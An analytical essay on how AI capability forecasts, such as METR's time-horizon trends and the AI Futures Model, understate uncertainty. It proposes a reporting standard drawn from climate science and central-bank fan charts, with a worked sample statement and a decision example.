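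Some measurement errors affect all systems together. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human task times of a factor of 2.3, which would turn a true horizon of 24 hours into a measured horizon of 55 or 10 hours, both outside Cotra's range. Published figures also change. METR's report on GPT-5 gave o3's horizon as 92 minutes, whereas Kwa and colleagues give 110 minutes.

A forecast can be scored on the growth it predicted between two systems tested on the same task suite. This cancels errors that all horizons share, but it does not remove noise in either result or errors that grow with task length.

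### Selection effects

A forecaster who tries many curves and reports the one with the best backtest will usually understate its error. Suppose six methods all have a true typical error of 10 percentage points, and each backtest estimates that error with an independent standard error of 2 points. The method with the best backtest will appear, on average, to have an error of 7.5 points. Real methods share data, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes the bias smaller. Finance researchers call this problem backtest overfitting, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites research on it.

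A forecaster can get an unbiased estimate by choosing the method on earlier cutoffs and scoring only that method on a later period. For frontier AI systems, that period may contain two or three releases.

The forecast also depends on the period used to estimate the trend. METR's figures imply a doubling time of about six and a half months between o3 and GPT-5, and two months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the slower rate gives about 38 hours at the end of the year and the faster rate about 500. A forecaster could pick either pair after seeing the data and present the result as the current trend.

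People also remember some forecasts more than others. If 20 forecasters each give a well-calibrated 90% interval, two will miss on average, and an article about only those two would make the whole group look incompetent. Steinhardt's 2021 exercise is famous for its MATH question, but it also included questions on video recognition, where the outcome was within a few points of the forecast, and on image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering, where progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

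Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Forecasts for MATH and Cotra's January forecast were too slow, but the rapid-progress scenario and the superexponential curve for 2025 were too fast. People discussed these cases because the outcomes were surprising, so counting them cannot show whether forecasts are usually too slow. That would take a complete list of forecasts, recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

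## How forecasters should report uncertainty

Groups that publish AI capability forecasts usually acknowledge their doubts, but they discuss most of them in the text and leave them out of the interval. A reader who sees only "2032, 95% interval 2031 to 2033" gets a range that assumes one curve is right. A better report would state that assumption, show the forecasts from other reasonable curves, and estimate the probability that the trend changes.

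### What forecasters publish now

| Publication | Included in the interval | Discussed in the text | No number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Choice of tasks, luck in individual runs | Success curve, human task times, other kinds of work | Chance that the trend changes |
| Epoch AI's three-year index forecast | Yearly rate of growth | Slower compute growth, AI-assisted research | Chance of either |
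| AI Futures Model | Parameters, many of them guesses | Unknown mistakes, shortage of training data | Feedback from the wider economy |
| METR's simple automation model | Eight parameters, all guesses | A slowdown in AI progress | Chance of that slowdown |

METR's most useful disclosure is a table in Alexander Barry's research note, which lists five sources of error, gives a rough size for most of them, and indicates that the published interval already includes the choice of tasks. Thomas Kwa adds in a companion note that the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. Error bars don't show this difference, nor do they show how useful AI systems' work is to researchers. In METR's November 2026 update, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of them useful, as Newsroom America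 reports.

Readers could easily misinterpret the error bars on Epoch AI's chart. Each bar shows how far an AI system's capability score would have to move to raise the fitting error by 5%, which does not correspond to any stated probability. Ho and colleagues do give a 95% interval for the yearly growth rate. They also used only the data up to September 2024 to forecast the following year, and the forecast was slightly too low because reasoning systems arrived just after the cutoff. They deliberately chose that date as a hard case, but a one-year check is weak evidence about their three-year forecast.

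The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates calculation from judgement most clearly. The model simulates when AI systems will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. The forecasters base some of its parameters on data and guess the others. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, publishes a personal forecast beside the model's output. In it, Lifland moves the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. A supplement lists every adjustment Lifland considered.

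In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI has now sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given this less than a 4% chance. The 1.7 figure is uncertain, but they could recognise the miss only because they had published a dated distribution. They went on to discuss what might have caused it.

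### Manski on incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" to mean exact conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One example in Manski's *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020) is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the effects depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond.

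Manski also describes "wishful extrapolation", in which an analyst assumes that a relation seen in one setting will hold in another. A forecaster who extends a trend to 2032 without giving a reason for its shape does the same thing.

Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less believable. Forecasters can address this by starting with weak assumptions and showing how much each further assumption narrows the answer. For the date of a 125-year time horizon, the 95% interval is open-ended if a plateau is a serious possibility, five years wide with three trend shapes, and 2.3 years wide with only a straight line.

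### Precedents from climate science and central banking

In its Fifth Assessment (2013), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gave its warming projection a lower probability than the spread of climate models implied. Under a high-emissions scenario, the middle 90% of the models projected 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. Taken at face value, that range has a 90% probability, which the IPCC calls "very likely". The IPCC called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for uncertainties that the spread leaves out.

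If the errors are normally distributed and the probability is exactly 66%, this correction makes the standard deviation 1.7 times the one the models imply. The IPCC kept the endpoints and lowered the probability attached to them, so readers could still see the models' own results. Capability forecasters could do the same, but they would probably need to lower the probability further, because climate models at least build on well-tested physics.

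The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of its inflation forecast in 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the latest data and together cover 90% of the probability. According to the Bank's guide, *The Inflation Report projections: understanding the fan chart* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), the Bank first sets the width from the forecast errors of the previous ten years. Its policymakers then widen or narrow the fan if they think the future is more or less uncertain than the past, and tilt it if they think the risks lie more on one side. The later charts for economic growth also fan out over the past, because statisticians revise old figures. Charts of AI time horizons also need to show uncertainty about both past values and the forecast.

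The fan charts also show the limits of relying on past errors. The decade before 2008 was unusually calm, and in the recession that followed, growth fell far below the range in the charts of early 2008. In a 2024 review for the Bank, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended replacing fan charts with alternative scenarios, partly because the charts conveyed little useful information. A capability forecast should therefore show the separate curves as well as the combined range.

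### A reporting standard

A forecast should begin by stating the event, the measure, the last data used and what the forecaster assumes will stay the same. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) does this well, giving the date "at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress". Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Readers also need the probability of those exceptions. If a 95% interval applies only when there is no slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the interval could contain the outcome as little as two thirds of the time.

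The chart should show several functional forms, including at least one that speeds up and one that slows down. Lifland and colleagues come close to this by listing dates from different methods for a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
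| Straight line in AI systems' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour savings | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months, but they are not independent. At least three of the methods use METR's findings about Anthropic or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would move several dates together. Such a chart should label the inputs its curves share.

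Forecasters should report parameter error separately from disagreement between functional forms, because different evidence reduces each. Data from more AI systems of the same kind would narrow the interval around each curve. Choosing between the curves requires other evidence, such as data on longer tasks or better knowledge of how fast developers can add compute. For the pooled 125-year dates, reporting only parameter error would omit most of the variance.

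Backtests should report coverage at the same time horizon as the forecast, because errors that look harmless at six months can be large at six years. When no such test is possible, the forecaster should explain why. For example, Kwa explains that older data can't test the simple model, which is mainly about AI automating AI research, because very little of that happened before 2025.

The chart should also mark where the measure stops being reliable. METR puts its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the chart itself, which is better than a footnote. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots beside the horizons. One compares how long each task takes humans with how difficult it is for AI systems, and the other shows each system's success rate across all task lengths instead of only the point where it crosses 50%.

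The task suite also limits which success rates can be measured reliably. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR's suite had 228 tasks in total. Very long horizons are also hard to measure, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, and the suite described in Kwa's note had no such tasks. A forecaster can still extend the curve that far, but should shade the region to show that nobody has yet defined how to measure horizons of that length.

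Forecasters should put a number on the chance of a structural break, though it has to be a judgement. Past breaks provide a rough starting point. If a forecaster counts one break in METR's seven years of data, and breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in the next six years is 58%. With two past breaks, it is 82%. The count is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' detection method found a near-doubling of growth in April 2024, but when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

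Finally, forecasters should publish their code, data and dated forecasts. METR's public data let Moss, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler test assumptions that METR had not tested. METR also keeps a dated list of changes, including its correction in March 2026. Some evidence has to stay private. In its study of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still can't check the conclusion, but they can see how much they are taking on trust.

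### A sample statement

The forecast "2032, 95% interval 2031 to 2033" matches Moss's straight-line forecast for a 125-year horizon. A report that meets the standard could read:

> **Forecast of 5 December 2026.** This forecast is for when a public AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of 125 working years on software tasks like METR's. It uses METR's results up to early 2026 and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The median date is July 2032, with a 10% chance of reaching the threshold by mid-2029 and a 25% chance by mid-2030. There is a 60% chance that recent growth continues without a slowdown, a 20% chance that the doubling time returns to seven months, which would put the date around 2036, and a 20% chance that growth levels off and the threshold is never reached. These probabilities are judgements. The 60% is split equally among three curves that fit the past about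 equally well. Their 95% intervals, which cover parameter error only, are June 2031 to October 2033 (constant doubling time), July 2028 to March 2032 (quadratic) and December 2028 to January 2033 (power law). METR's existing measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and the threshold is nearly 14 doublings higher. The intervals also treat human task times as exact. If those times are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by about five months at the current pace. The two accelerating curves allow for a gradual speed-up but not for a sudden one, which would make early dates more likely. No backtest covers forecasts six years ahead, because the data begin in 2019. The code, the data and a chart of all five curves accompany this statement.

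The five equally weighted curves from the section on combining forecasts happen to have the same median as the straight line, but the original 95% interval, 2031 to 2033, contains only about 24% of their combined probability. Another 36% falls before the interval, 20% after it, and 20% on "never". Even the IPCC's term "likely" would be far too strong for that interval.

The statement is about 250 words longer than the original. A headline could shorten it to "about 2032, but quite possibly before 2030 or never", which is vaguer than a three-year interval but much closer to what the evidence supports.

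### Whether wide intervals can guide a decision

Officials often want one number. Manski retells a story, possibly apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The complaint has some merit, because officials can't choose an action from a forecast alone if it includes almost every outcome. But many decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, and officials can clearly determine that from a wide distribution.

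Suppose a government agency plans a team to respond to accidents and attacks involving very capable AI systems. The team takes two years to build. If the agency starts at the beginning of 2027, the team is ready at the start of 2029. If it waits two years, it saves $40 million but has no team during 2029 and 2030. If an AI system reaches the 125-year threshold in those two years, the lack of a team costs $500 million. The agency should start now if the chance of that is above

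40 / 500 = 8%

| Forecast | Median | Chance of arrival in 2029 or 2030 | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line alone | July 2032 | 0.6% | $3 million | Wait |
| Sample statement | July 2032 | 27% | $134 million | Start now |

Both forecasts have the same median, so an official would also need the probability in the early tail to tell which choice was better. If waiting saved $200 million instead, the threshold would be 40%, and the agency should wait under either forecast.

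A similar rule applies when an agency has to choose a date to be ready by. If each year late does as much harm as each year early, the best target is the median. If each year late does nine times as much harm, the best target is the 10th percentile, which is about September 2031 for the straight line and mid-2029 for the sample statement. As the harms become more unequal, the best target moves further into the tail and depends more on the assumed shape of the trend.

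Forecasters can also link their forecasts to choices. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend forecasts that compare outcomes under different policies, along with triggers for revising plans. One of their example triggers is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. An agency that isn't ready to pay for a full team could fund the planning now and hire staff when such a trigger occurs.

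### Arbitrary judgement and simple trends

Leaving out the probabilities in the sample statement and reporting only the straight-line interval would in effect give a plateau and an acceleration a probability of zero. Zero is harder to defend than 20% or 40%, even though someone else would choose different numbers.

A forecaster can also show how much a decision depends on the judgement. For the agency, starting now is the better choice if the two accelerating curves have a combined weight of at least 12%, and the sample statement gives them 40%. Officials who disagree about the exact weights could therefore still agree on what to do.

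Some evidence suggests that judgement can help. For the group's earlier model, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. By the end of 2025, Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. But the adjustments at the end of 2025 again moved the forecast later, and the surprise of 2026 was that AI research had sped up. Forecasters who widen an interval should consider both ends, and publish the original and adjusted versions so that others can score each.

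A better objection is that simple trends are easier to check. Kwa gives this as one reason METR uses a plain logistic curve, along with the shortage of tasks and the computing time needed for about 300,000 fits. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing one of them, which controls how quickly the doublings get easier, could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's replacement has eight parameters, took about 15 hours to build and write up, and reached broadly similar conclusions. Mistakes can also go unnoticed in complicated models, as the bug in the *AI 2027* forecast did.

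A simple curve can still have a wide interval. The sample statement consists of four simple trends and a chance of a plateau, and a reader could reproduce it in a spreadsheet. Forecasters should keep the straight line on the chart, labelled as one of the curves, because its errors are easy to measure and a more complicated method should have to outperform it.
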